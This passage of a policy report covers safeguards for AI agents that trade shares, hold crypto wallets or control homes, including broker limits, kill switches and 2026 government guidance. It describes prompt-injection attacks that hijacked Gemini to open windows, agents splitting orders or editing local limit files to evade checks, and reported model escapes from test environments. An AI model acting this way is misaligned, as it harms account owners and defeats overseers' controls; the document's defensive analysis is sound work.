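Neither rule specifies a numerical limit. The US rule calls for "appropriate" thresholds, so a broker can set a limit too high to be useful and still appear to comply. To discourage this, the rule requires the broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. But Knight was already subject to the rule in 2012, so a legal duty to have controls doesn't ensure that they work.

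The credit checks in Rule 15c3-5 exist mainly to limit the broker's own financial exposure, and a customer who loses $5,000 of their own money creates none. An agent could therefore lose a customer's entire deposit through a series of bad trades without breaking any of these limits.

### An agent that buys too much

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy 1,000 shares at $50, which should cost $50,000. The broker rejects any order above $250,000 and stops accepting orders once the account's total for the day reaches $500,000.

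| What the agent sends | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One order for 100,000 shares | $5 million | The order limit blocks it |
| Orders for 1,000 shares, again and again | $50,000 each | Ten go through, then the daily limit blocks the rest |
| One order for 1,000 shares because of false news | $50,000 | It goes through |
| One order for 1,000 shares to help a fraudster push up the price | $50,000 | It goes through |

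The order limit blocks every order with extra zeros but lets the repeated orders through, because each is the size the customer wanted. The daily limit stops the repeated orders, but by then the customer owns 10,000 shares instead of 1,000. If the price falls by 2% before anyone notices, they lose $10,000 instead of $1,000.

A limit on repeated orders would help here. If the broker disabled the agent after three identical orders, the customer would own 3,000 shares. But some legitimate strategies send many identical orders, so a low limit would keep interrupting them. RTS 6 lets the firm choose the limit and requires a designated member of staff to switch the strategy back on, so the agent can't reset its own counter.

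The daily limit also has to count every order as soon as it is sent, as RTS 6 requires. If the limit counted only confirmed purchases and confirmations took a minute to arrive, an agent sending one order a second could send 60 orders, worth $3 million, before the total changed.

An agent could also get past a size limit by splitting the 100,000 shares into 100 orders of 1,000. It might do this because an attacker told it to, or because it was trying to complete its task after a rejection. ESMA expects firms to check the original order as well as the pieces, and to add up the pieces in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. If the original order was recorded as 1,000 shares, the second piece would already exceed it. This comparison only works if someone records what the customer asked for. If the agent submits every purchase as a new order, the broker has no original to compare it with.

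None of these checks deals with the last two cases in the table. The DFSA's paper distinguishes between controlling the actions an agent may take and controlling the outcomes its owner intends. Price and size limits control actions, so they allow a purchase of 1,000 shares at the market price even if the news behind it is false.

*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes how criminals are stealing the logins of brokers' representatives and using the accounts of the representatives' customers to push up the share prices of small companies. Each login opens every account the representative handles, so the criminals could keep each account's purchases well below its limit and still move the price.

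### When a warning is not a block

ESMA distinguishes "hard blocks", which a trader can't override, from "soft blocks", which give a warning but let the order through if the trader insists. ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks, and strongly recommends adding soft blocks at lower thresholds. In the example, the broker might send a warning at $100,000 and refuse the order at $250,000.

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up without having to read all the warnings in it. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell it gradually. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million.

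The controls removed more than half of the mistaken order, but the rest was still over 3,000 times the intended size. A single hard block on the order's total would have been much more effective than hundreds of warnings.

A soft block makes even less sense for an agent that trades alone. If the software sends the warning back to the model, the model may try to bypass it. The warning should go to a person, and the order should wait until that person responds. If nobody is available, the broker should treat the soft block as a hard one.

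Share prices in the Nordic countries fell sharply on the day of Citigroup's mistake. ESMA and national regulators followed up in 2024 with a review of pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had these controls and used them in risk management, but practices often differed and were "not always robust". The review is useful because it covers many firms, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

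ESMA now expects firms to count how often each control triggers. Those counts will help, but they are easy to misread, because a limit may never trigger either when the trader is very careful or when the limit is far too high. Firms also need to send deliberately faulty orders in a test environment to see whether the controls catch them.

### The kill switch

A kill switch cancels a trading system's open orders and blocks new ones. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so it can stop one faulty agent without shutting down everything else.

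Cancelling orders is not enough if the faulty program keeps sending more. RTS 6 separately requires arrangements to shut down the algorithm. A firm that provides direct access must also be able to stop a client's order flow. The firm needs to test these functions together, because an agent whose orders are cancelled might send them again.

A person usually has to decide to use the kill switch, which takes time. Under RTS 6, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor algorithms in real time, and their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At about 1,500 trades a second, Knight's router would have made 7,500 trades in those five seconds and lost over $850,000. Staff would still have had to understand the alert and find the right switch. For fast systems, automatic limits have to hold the loss down until a person can act.

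Retail customers have a simpler kill switch. Robinhood (2026) advertises that they can disable an agent instantly. An order already waiting at an exchange can still be filled without the agent, so a customer should also check for open orders after disabling it. A kill switch also doesn't sell shares the agent has already bought.

The off switch should work without the agent's cooperation. Typing "stop trading" into the chat only sends a request to the model, which may be busy with another task or following someone else's instructions. Revoking the agent's access at the broker works even if the model never reads the message.

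### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges have their own protections, which apply to all traders. In the US, price bands prevent a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day, so a share that has averaged $50 can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

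A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Regulators introduced the price bands and lowered the thresholds for halts after the flash crash of 2010.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a companion to RTS 6, places similar duties on European exchanges, which must have arrangements to manage volatility, suspend a member's access and cancel orders and trades. ESMA says that trading firms should not rely solely on an exchange's controls. An exchange can see that an order would move the price, but it can't tell whether the customer can afford it.

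Price bands and halts give people time to check the news. During a five-minute pause, traders can find out that a report of an explosion is false, and some will then place orders to buy. A pause also interrupts a loop in which programs react to each other's sales. Bands and halts are therefore among the few protections against the crowd of similar agents described earlier, because limits on individual agents may not be triggered.

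They protect an individual customer much less. The agent in the example could buy 10,000 shares of a large company without noticeably moving the price. A share could also lose half its price over several hours without triggering a pause if it fell slowly enough, because the band moves with the average price.

The market-wide halts worked as designed in March 2020. They stopped trading on four days, and it resumed in an orderly way. Price bands have a more mixed record. On August 24, 2015, they caused more than 1,200 pauses, many of them in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares, but with so many pauses they could not tell what those shares were worth. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. An agent trading on those prices would have been using genuine but badly misleading exchange data.

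### Surveillance afterwards

Surveillance looks for patterns that a single order can't show. Under RTS 6, a firm's automated surveillance system must cover all its orders, including its clients', and be able to replay them. If the system finds signs of manipulation, it must raise an alert by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if part of the process is manual. Staff then report suspicious trades to the firm's compliance team, which may have to tell the authorities.

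Replaying orders across accounts can catch a fraudster who uses 50 customers' accounts to buy the same obscure share. Each purchase looks harmless on its own, but 50 within ten minutes look suspicious. The replay can also help detect an agent that has learned to spoof, because it shows the agent placing orders and then cancelling them.

Learned collusion would be much harder to find. The programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations never communicated, and each order was an ordinary purchase or sale. A regulator would have to show that prices were less competitive than they should have been, without knowing the competitive price.

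Firms also have to compare their records with those of their brokers and exchanges. This should reveal an order that the firm never meant to send, but only if the firm logs the agent's decision before any tool can alter it. If the firm logs the order only after a compromised tool has changed 1,000 shares to 10,000, the records will match. Robinhood says its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, which would show the discrepancy.

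After a trade, a broker may compensate the customer, and an exchange sometimes cancels trades at obviously wrong prices, but neither is likely to reverse a purchase that an agent made at the market price because of a false headline.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

The binding rules in this area apply to AI agents but don't mention them. Rule 15c3-5 applies to an order regardless of what software produced it. ESMA notes that RTS 6 and the law behind it don't specifically address AI either. Most of what regulators have published about agents is non-binding advice or observation.

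The US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, has published the most. Its annual oversight report included a section on generative AI for the first time in FINRA (2025). In January 2026, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which lists six types of agent that brokers were exploring, including "trade execution agents" that analyse the market, form a strategy and trade. Ruppert warned that agents may exceed their authority and that their many steps can make a decision hard to trace. He stated that the article creates no new requirements, but reminded brokers that existing rules still apply when they use AI.

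FINRA's next annual report, published on December 7, 2026, goes further and suggests narrow access, detailed logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents away from systems for trading, payments and changes to accounts. According to Almazora, a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

That last suggestion is the strictest. It makes sense for an agent that summarises research or answers customers' questions, but it is hard to reconcile with a trade execution agent, which is useless without access to trading. The other suggestions are more useful for agents that have to trade. For brokers, the report is neither permission nor a ban.

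In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions about trading agents and asked for answers by July 31. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended funding limits, order limits or approval procedures, and whether brokers keep all their usual duties when a customer brings an outside agent. They also asked it to reconsider the issues behind a proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2025.

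The most important question is about brokers' duties. Rule 15c3-5 clearly still applies to the orders, but a broker also has duties when it recommends an investment. If Robinhood's own agent suggests a share, the recommendation presumably comes from Robinhood. If a customer's outside agent picks the share, Robinhood can argue that it only carried out an instruction. The customer may then have no one to hold responsible except the AI company, which usually isn't registered as a broker or adviser.

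The SEC also publishes its inspection priorities each year. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that the 2027 priorities include "super intelligence threats" alongside fees and complex products. The priorities show firms what inspectors will look at but don't create new duties.

ESMA's briefing is also non-binding, but it interprets binding rules. It asks firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set pre-trade controls, even if a conventional algorithm sends the orders. This is good advice because a language model that reads headlines may suddenly recommend selling everything, and the algorithm will act on that recommendation. ESMA also says that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This will be difficult with a large language model because the explanation it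 gives may not be the real reason for the trade.

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, so firms there have the same basic duties as EU firms on testing, limits and kill switches. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. In the same year, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead many firms to take similar positions and make a market shock worse, but the warning does not impose limits on any firm's agents.

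### Wallets without a broker

Anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet's private key can sign transactions that move the wallet's money. On a decentralised exchange, the agent usually trades with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. The contract accepts any valid transaction without checking whether the agent's owner can afford it or wanted it.

Some cryptocurrency trading goes through a company that can refuse an order or freeze an account. Finder reports that one such company, the exchange operator Coinbase, introduced a tool for agents in June 2026. When an agent trades directly from its own wallet, no broker applies price and credit checks, and usually no exchange can pause the market.

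The main substitute is a spending limit. Its strength depends on where it is enforced, because some agents hold the key themselves. Mao and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework in which the model can control the key directly or be authorized to sign for the owner.

| Where the limit is | Who could get around it |
|---|---|
| In the agent's instructions or its own software | A hijacked agent that holds the key |
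| In a separate service that signs transactions | Someone who takes over the service or the owner's login |
| In a smart contract that holds the money | Someone who steals the owner's key or finds a flaw in the contract |

Telling an agent to spend no more than $500 a day gives almost no protection if the agent holds a key that can spend everything. A separate signing service is more like a broker's control, because it can refuse a transaction whatever the agent has decided. The owner should not let the agent log in to that service. A spending limit that could be changed from the agent's control dashboard would not have stopped the aixbt theft.

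Mao and colleagues say ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, provides spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority. In early 2026 it was still a draft and not widely used. But the standard mainly deals with agents' identity and reputation, so a wallet that supports it may not limit spending.

The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, is further along. An agent that buys data or computing power can open a session with a fixed amount set aside and make many small payments from it. The owner can lose only that amount in a session. This is a good design for purchases, but it doesn't assess whether an investment is good.

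A daily limit also restarts every day, so it doesn't cap the total loss. If a thief can spend $500 a day from a wallet and the owner notices after ten days, the loss can reach $5,000. The owner can reduce the possible loss by keeping less money in the wallet or by setting a total limit that only they can renew.

Many tokens let a wallet's owner authorise a smart contract to withdraw tokens later, sometimes without any limit. The authorising transaction costs almost nothing, so a control that counts only the money leaving the wallet today would miss it. The signing service needs to check what a transaction permits as well as what it spends, and a list of approved contracts helps.

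A spending limit also doesn't control the price. An agent could stay within a $500 limit and pay $500 for a token worth $5. Decentralised exchanges usually let a trader set the minimum they will accept in return, which works like a price collar, but the agent often sets that minimum itself. A broker's collar is safer because the agent can't change it. For a wallet to give the same protection, its signing service would have to compare each trade's price with an independent one and refuse the trade if the difference is too large.

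## Do controls still work when they move between domains?

A spending limit works much the same for an office assistant that pays invoices as for a trading agent. Stopping the agent transfers less well. It makes most factory robots safe, but it can't unsend an assistant's email, and it can leave a trading firm holding shares it meant to keep for only a second.

| Control | Assistant | Robot | Trading system |
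|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Prevents further actions but doesn't recall data | Usually removes the danger, unless the robot needs power to balance | Prevents new orders but leaves the firm with what it has bought |
| Human approval | Works for a few important messages or payments | Works for a task but is too slow for each movement | Works for occasional trades but not for thousands of orders a second |
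| Hard numerical limits | Work for payments but mostly not for messages | Work for speed, force and distance | Work for price, order size and total exposure |
| Undoing | Works for files with saved versions but not for leaked data | Works for a misplaced crate but not for an injury | Needs a new trade at a new price |

### Stopping

Stopping a robot removes most of the danger, which comes from its movement, although a humanoid may fall over without power. An investment, however, can lose money while nobody is trading. Suppose an algorithm buys $1 million of shares and is about to hedge them by selling futures contracts worth the same amount, so that a fall in the market would cost the firm very little. If someone uses the kill switch between the two orders, the shares stay unhedged and a 3% fall costs the firm $30,000, even though the switch worked correctly. Selling everything at once isn't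 reliable either, because a large, hurried sale pushes the price down. It is better to block orders that add risk but still let a person, or a simple separate program, place orders that reduce it.

Cancelling open orders can also increase the risk. Many investors leave their broker a stop order, which automatically sells a share if its price falls to a chosen level. *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) reports a warning from the US broker tastytrade that cancelling a stop order immediately changes the customer's risk.

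Leaving the orders open also causes problems. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, revoking an agent's access at that broker doesn't automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders, so mistaken orders stay open along with protective ones. The protection is also brief, because agents that trade there without approval can only place orders that expire at the end of the day. A customer who shuts off an agent on Monday afternoon may therefore own unprotected shares on Tuesday.

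Stopping an assistant after a leak is still worthwhile if it has more messages to send, but it can leave a job half finished. If the office worker stops it while it is telling 40 suppliers about a new delivery address, some will deliver to the old one.

### Human approval

The office worker's assistant might send 20 emails a day. If each takes ten seconds to check, the worker can approve them all in under four minutes. At the same ten seconds per check, a trading system that sends 1,000 orders a second would create nearly three hours of checking for every second it runs.

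People who run fast systems therefore approve many actions at once. A trading firm authorises an algorithm before releasing it, and a worker gives a robot a task rather than directing each movement. This is reasonable as long as other controls, such as order limits and protective stops, apply to each action.

Consumer services sometimes copy the approval step without the limits. On the US platform Public, a customer can approve a strategy once and let an agent run it. Inskip found that Public doesn't ask before each trade, doesn't let customers set a cap and has no practice mode with simulated money. An EU investment firm would have to test the same strategy and set limits before releasing it.

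An approval step also needs a person. tastytrade's software won't place an order without a confirmation code from a trial run of exactly that order. This prevents an agent from previewing an order for one share and then buying 1,000. But the agent obtains and uses the code itself, so it can still confirm a mistaken decision to buy the wrong stock. tastytrade tells customers that the code isn't human approval.

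Even a person with plenty of time may not recognise a bad trade. Inskip asked Claude to draft an options trade on USO, an oil fund. Claude chose the later of two expiry dates, partly because it offered an extra week at the same cost. Inskip calculated that the extra week was a disadvantage, because if the fund reached its target price just before the earlier date, Claude's choice would be worth about $6.30 and the earlier-dated trade about $8.30. Inskip has 15 years of experience in the industry, but many ordinary customers would have approved the trade, however carefully they read it.

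### Undoing

An owner can usually undo an action if all its effects are still within the owner's control. The office worker can restore a deleted file from a backup, and the crate robot can carry a crate back. But once a confidential message reaches a supplier, the company can only ask the supplier to delete it.

A trade also involves someone else, who is normally entitled to keep their side of it. Public warns customers that they can't reverse executed transactions. They can make the opposite trade, but only at the current price. If an agent buys 1,000 shares at $50 by mistake and the price falls to $49 before the customer notices, selling them loses $1,000. If the price has risen to $51, the customer makes $1,000. Restoring a file takes about the same effort whenever someone does it, but the cost of undoing a trade depends on the price at the time, so nobody knows it in advance.

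### Which actions have a measurable safe range?

A hard numerical limit works only if ordinary code can measure the limited quantity without relying on the agent, and if staying within the limit keeps the harm acceptably small. A robot arm's speed and force meet both conditions when the arm bumps into someone with a padded gripper. The size of an order also meets them when a customer buys shares with their own money, because a $500 purchase can't lose more than $500.

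The meaning of a message mostly can't be limited to a range like this. "We accept the new delivery date" and "We accept the new price" are about the same length and go to the same supplier, but the second could cost the company thousands of dollars. Code can count a message's recipients or measure its attachments. A limit of five recipients would block a mass phishing email, but not a single message that leaks a customer list to one person.

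Payments are an exception among an assistant's actions. Robinhood (2026) offers a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit that only the customer controls. One of its suggested requests is to buy the ingredients for a custom cake for no more than $50. A $50 limit on the card would work whatever the model does, like a broker's order limit. But it wouldn't prevent harm unrelated to price. The agent could still spend $40 on ingredients that contain nuts when the cake is for a child with a nut allergy.

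Robots can also cause harm while moving gently. A household robot might put a bottle of bleach in the fridge next to the juice, moving slowly and gripping the bottle with the right force. Every sensor reading would be normal, but someone might get hurt hours later.

Most actions therefore have a part that code can measure and a part that it can't:

| Action | What a limit can check | What it misses |
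|---|---|---|
| A robot moves a bottle | Speed, force and area | Whether the bottle belongs there |
| A trading agent buys shares | Price and amount | Whether the news behind the purchase is true |
| An assistant pays an invoice | Amount and recipient | Whether anyone ordered the goods |
| An assistant sends an email | Number of recipients and size of attachments | Whether the message is true, wise or confidential |

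A list of approved options can fill some of these gaps. Code can't judge whether a payment is wise, but it can check whether the company has approved the supplier's bank account. AuthGuard-R, described earlier, applies a similar check to a hospital robot's destinations. Webull, another US broker, lets customers restrict an agent to particular shares. Lists suit routine work, but they hinder an agent that needs to find something new, such as a cheaper supplier.

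### When an assistant controls a home

When an assistant also controls machines, an attack that starts with a message can have physical effects. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on their own accounts, using calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to hijack Google's Gemini assistants. The results included opening an apartment's windows and switching on its boiler, as well as deleting calendar events, leaking emails and streaming video of the user.

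The boiler and the windows need different controls. A boiler normally has a thermostat and a safety cut-out that prevent it from overheating, whoever switched it on. A window has no equivalent, because fully open is a normal position. Whether an open window is dangerous depends on things the motor can't measure, such as whether anyone is home. Nassi and colleagues rate the safety impact as moderate for an unwanted boiler activation and severe for an open window, because a burglar could climb in. Closing the window later would not recover anything stolen.

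The researchers scored the threats they analysed for impact and likelihood, and classified 73% of them as high to critical risks. This doesn't mean that 73% of attacks succeed. They adapted the scoring method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. The method grades disruption by how hard it is to reverse, which suits assistants well.

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google says it deployed defences to all users before the researchers published their work. It added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and filters that detect prompt injection. The researchers estimate that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the attacks had opened physical windows. In a later post, Google described prompt injection as a problem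 without a final fix, as OpenAI has.

These fixes all apply to the assistant. They make a hijacked assistant less likely to send a harmful command, but the window will still open if the command gets through. Homes usually lack the separate safety system that a factory would have to catch some of these commands.

Device makers can add their own check. Google's *Secondary User Verification* describes a feature that lets developers require a second factor before a voice command opens a door or turns off a security camera. Developers can choose which actions need it, and can skip it when the owner's key fob is near the door. This control is worth borrowing from online banking because a hostile calendar invitation can't supply the second factor.

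Leaving the decision to the assistant is less reliable. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, moralesvicente, a community specialist on Google's Nest forum, told a user that Gemini blocked security-related actions such as unlocking a door. One suggested alternative was switching back to the older Google Assistant, which still allowed them. The protection therefore depended on which assistant the owner used, and an owner in a hurry had a reason to choose the less restrictive one. A list of security-related actions also has to be complete, including, for example, opening a ground-floor window as well as unlocking the front door.

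### When an assistant trades shares

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can now trade through a brokerage account. Inskip reviewed 14 US brokers and found that seven had official connections for this, all launched in 2026. These were the main limits on November 2:

| Broker | Approval of each order | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Required, except in its Autonomous Trading service | Autonomous agents trade in a separate, cash-funded part of the account |
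| TradeStation | Required | The account's existing permissions and risk controls |
| Webull | Required on the connection that Webull hosts, but not on local ones | Optional caps on order size, a list of permitted shares and a read-only mode |
| Robinhood | Optional, and off by default for connected agents | A separate account, but no cap on each order |
| tastytrade | Not required, but each order needs a trial run | A default cap of $50,000 on the buying power an order can use |
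| Public | Not required once the customer approves a strategy | An optional separate account, but no caps that customers can set |
| Moomoo | Optional | No separate account for the agent |

All seven brokers had changed their service since July 31, so a customer should check the current terms.

An agent's autonomy can grow quickly. When Interactive Brokers (2026) announced its connection to Claude on June 1, it promised that the client would approve every trade. Less than five months later, it launched Autonomous Trading, which lets qualifying customers' agents trade without that approval. These agents can't borrow money, sell short or buy penny stocks, and the broker slows down their orders. Slowing the orders is a particularly good idea because it makes human supervision more realistic. A person can follow an agent that places one order a minute but could not have kept up with Knight's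 router.

To qualify, a customer must approve and execute at least ten agent-drafted trades of $100 or more over two weeks. This gives the customer some practice but provides little evidence about the agent. Even ten perfect drafts would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 26%, and the trial is unlikely to include an attack.

The broker's and the exchange's usual controls still apply to an order from ChatGPT. Inskip included only brokers whose connections don't let an agent withdraw or transfer money, so stealing money from an account is harder than wasting it. But Public's customers have reason to check what they are authorising, because Inskip notes that its disclosure for automated strategies lists money transfers among the actions an agent can take.

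Trading controls do much less to protect information. Interactive Brokers authorises access to one account at a time, while a connected Robinhood agent can read all of the customer's accounts there. Suppose the office worker connects the same assistant to a mailbox and to Robinhood. A hostile email might cause it to send a list of the worker's holdings to a stranger, and no order limit would prevent that. The email might also cause it to buy a nearly worthless share without exceeding any limit. The broker would see only an ordinary purchase, and the email would be in the AI company's records, so both companies might lack the information needed to recognise the attack.

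Some of the limits in the table are also weaker than they look. tastytrade's connection and one of Webull's, which has a default limit of $10,000 per order, run on the customer's computer. An agent that can edit files on that computer might be able to change those limits, unlike limits on the broker's servers.

If a trade goes wrong, the customer will probably bear the loss. Interactive Brokers holds customers responsible for every order from their account. According to Roberts, Robinhood argues that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that following its suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. That comparison is weak for an agent that can also place the trade. Roberts notes that the law is unsettled.

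The largest gap is when an assistant doesn't use the official connection. An assistant that can operate a browser could trade on the broker's ordinary website, logged in as the customer. Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link an AI provider, including browser-based agents, give it full control of the account "without any controls or limits". The broker's checks on every order should still work, but the separate pot of cash and the ban on borrowing might not. The website may also allow withdrawals. A second factor would help here too, if the code goes to the customer's phone rather than a mailbox the assistant can read.

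## What do general rules for AI agents add to the sector rules?

The rules for machinery and trading apply no matter what software gives the command, but each covers only its own sector. If a hostile email makes the office worker's assistant buy shares, the trading rules cover the order but not the email. In 2026 several governments published rules or advice for all kinds of AI agents, which could help with such cases, though nearly all of it is voluntary.

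### The joint guidance of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published voluntary guidance on agents that run on language models. It sorts the risks into five groups:

| Risk group | What it covers | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more permissions than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's permissions to approve payments |
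| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A support agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent does something its owner didn't intend | An agent disables security updates to maximise uptime |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass on errors or attacks | One agent invents a result and the next treats it as fact |
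| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents approve a payment together, and their logs don't show which one made the mistake |

Privilege matters most, because an agent's permissions limit how much harm a failure in any of the other groups can do.

Many of the recommended controls are familiar, such as least privilege, sandboxes, short-lived credentials and lists of approved tools. Others are more specific to agents. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the organisation should keep a register of its agents and refuse access to any that aren't on it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. A person should review any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it, which would have stopped the insider who asked the patch agent to clean up the firewall logs.

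The agencies recommend that agents stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. This suits an office assistant, but stopping can be dangerous for a driverless car and costly for a trading system.

### Only low-risk tasks?

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Current uses, such as Robinhood's trading agents and Amazon's warehouse robots, go far beyond this. Even the office worker's assistant arguably goes against the advice, since most work mailboxes contain something sensitive.

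The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners conclude that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. That is probably the best way to read their guidance, which seems inconsistent about whether agents should do only low-risk tasks. Its introduction notes that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure. It also recommends that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if every task were low-risk.

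Whether a task is low-risk also depends on the controls around it. A small, separate account makes share trading much less risky, and an independent safety system does the same for a robot arm. A company that judged these tasks by name alone would ban some reasonable uses. It might also approve an agent that can read every mailbox in the company, because its task of summarising email sounds harmless.

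The agencies also suggest that, before automating a repetitive task, an organisation consider whether it could simplify or drop the task. For example, it could stop producing a weekly report that nobody reads instead of having an agent write it.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, began a broader programme called the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Its three parts are helping industry write technical standards, encouraging open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and researching agents' security and identity. Any guidelines it produces will be voluntary.

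NIST started the programme with consultations. In January, it asked for advice on securing agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software, including how to undo an agent's unwanted actions and manage its interactions with machinery. A second consultation, which closed in April, covered how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do.

NIST has since published a summary of the responses to its January questions and two blog posts on identity. Fisher (2026) argued in August, in *Back to the Future*, that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until December 18. Common terms would help, since companies can't easily compare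 attacks they describe differently. But none of these publications is a finished standard that a buyer could ask a supplier to meet.

### The October 2026 incident practices

The most detailed US document covers agents that go beyond their instructions while developers train or test them. It followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations and websites, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

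NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), which Johnson describes as the US government's preferred term. The document isn't limited to systems cleverer than people, since it defines an "SI agent" in almost the same words that NIST used for an AI agent in January. The main change is from "AI" to "SI".

The ten practices are voluntary and fall into five stages:

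| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit the damage and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

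The preparations include limiting network access to approved destinations, running drills, agreeing on how to score an incident's severity, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. Developers should also work with independent auditors. Johnson adds that senior executives should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This seems wise because the team running a test may be under pressure to finish it.

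*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although its practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. The practices are especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The paper contains little written for a factory with a language-model robot or a customer with a trading agent.

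The definition of an incident is narrow in another way. An "SI control incident" is a significant action that breaks the operator's rules or controls without instruction from the operator or an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. Claude's false murder tip would probably qualify, but if an email tricked an assistant into leaking a mailbox, the leak would not.

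It makes sense for researchers to distinguish a model that misbehaves by itself from one that an attacker has hijacked, because the two need different repairs, but the distinction is awkward for people handling an incident. If an assistant makes a strange purchase, the company has to respond before it knows whether instructions on a web page caused the purchase, which may take days to find out.

In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes the practices more broadly. It encourages every organisation that uses SI to adopt them, and it defines a control incident as a significant action outside the user's intent, which would include prompt injection. Someone who read only the press release would therefore misunderstand who the document is for and what it covers.

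### UK and Canadian guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published voluntary advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises its recommendation to start small, apply ordinary security practices from the beginning and plan for failure. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the test that an agent isn't ready if its owner can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. This test is useful, but few companies can claim to understand why a large language model chose a particular action, so monitoring and containing it are more realistic goals.

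The NCSC added interim advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that organisations should not rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. They should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. The NCSC is still writing the formal guidance that will replace this advice.

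Canada helped write the joint guidance in May. In December, *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) reported new federal recommendations on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong. These recommendations are also voluntary.

### How the EU AI Act treats the three domains

The EU AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents. Most of its duties depend on what a system is for. An AI system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as selecting job applicants, or performs a safety function in certain regulated products.

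The office worker's assistant is normally not high-risk. Its provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but that does not stop a prompt injection. The recruiter's system that scores CVs is high-risk, because selecting applicants is on the list of high-risk uses. Its provider will have to manage risks, keep logs and protect the system against people who try to manipulate its results, for example with a hidden line in a CV. The provider must also design the system so that human supervisors can understand its limits and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much.

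The EU AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not trading systems. A trading algorithm whose rules people wrote entirely by hand probably doesn't count as AI under the Act. Trading firms in the EU still have to follow RTS 6, so the omission matters less for them than for private customers who connect their own agents.

The 2026 amendment left the main technical requirements for robots to the Machinery Regulation. Robots built exclusively for military use fall outside both laws.

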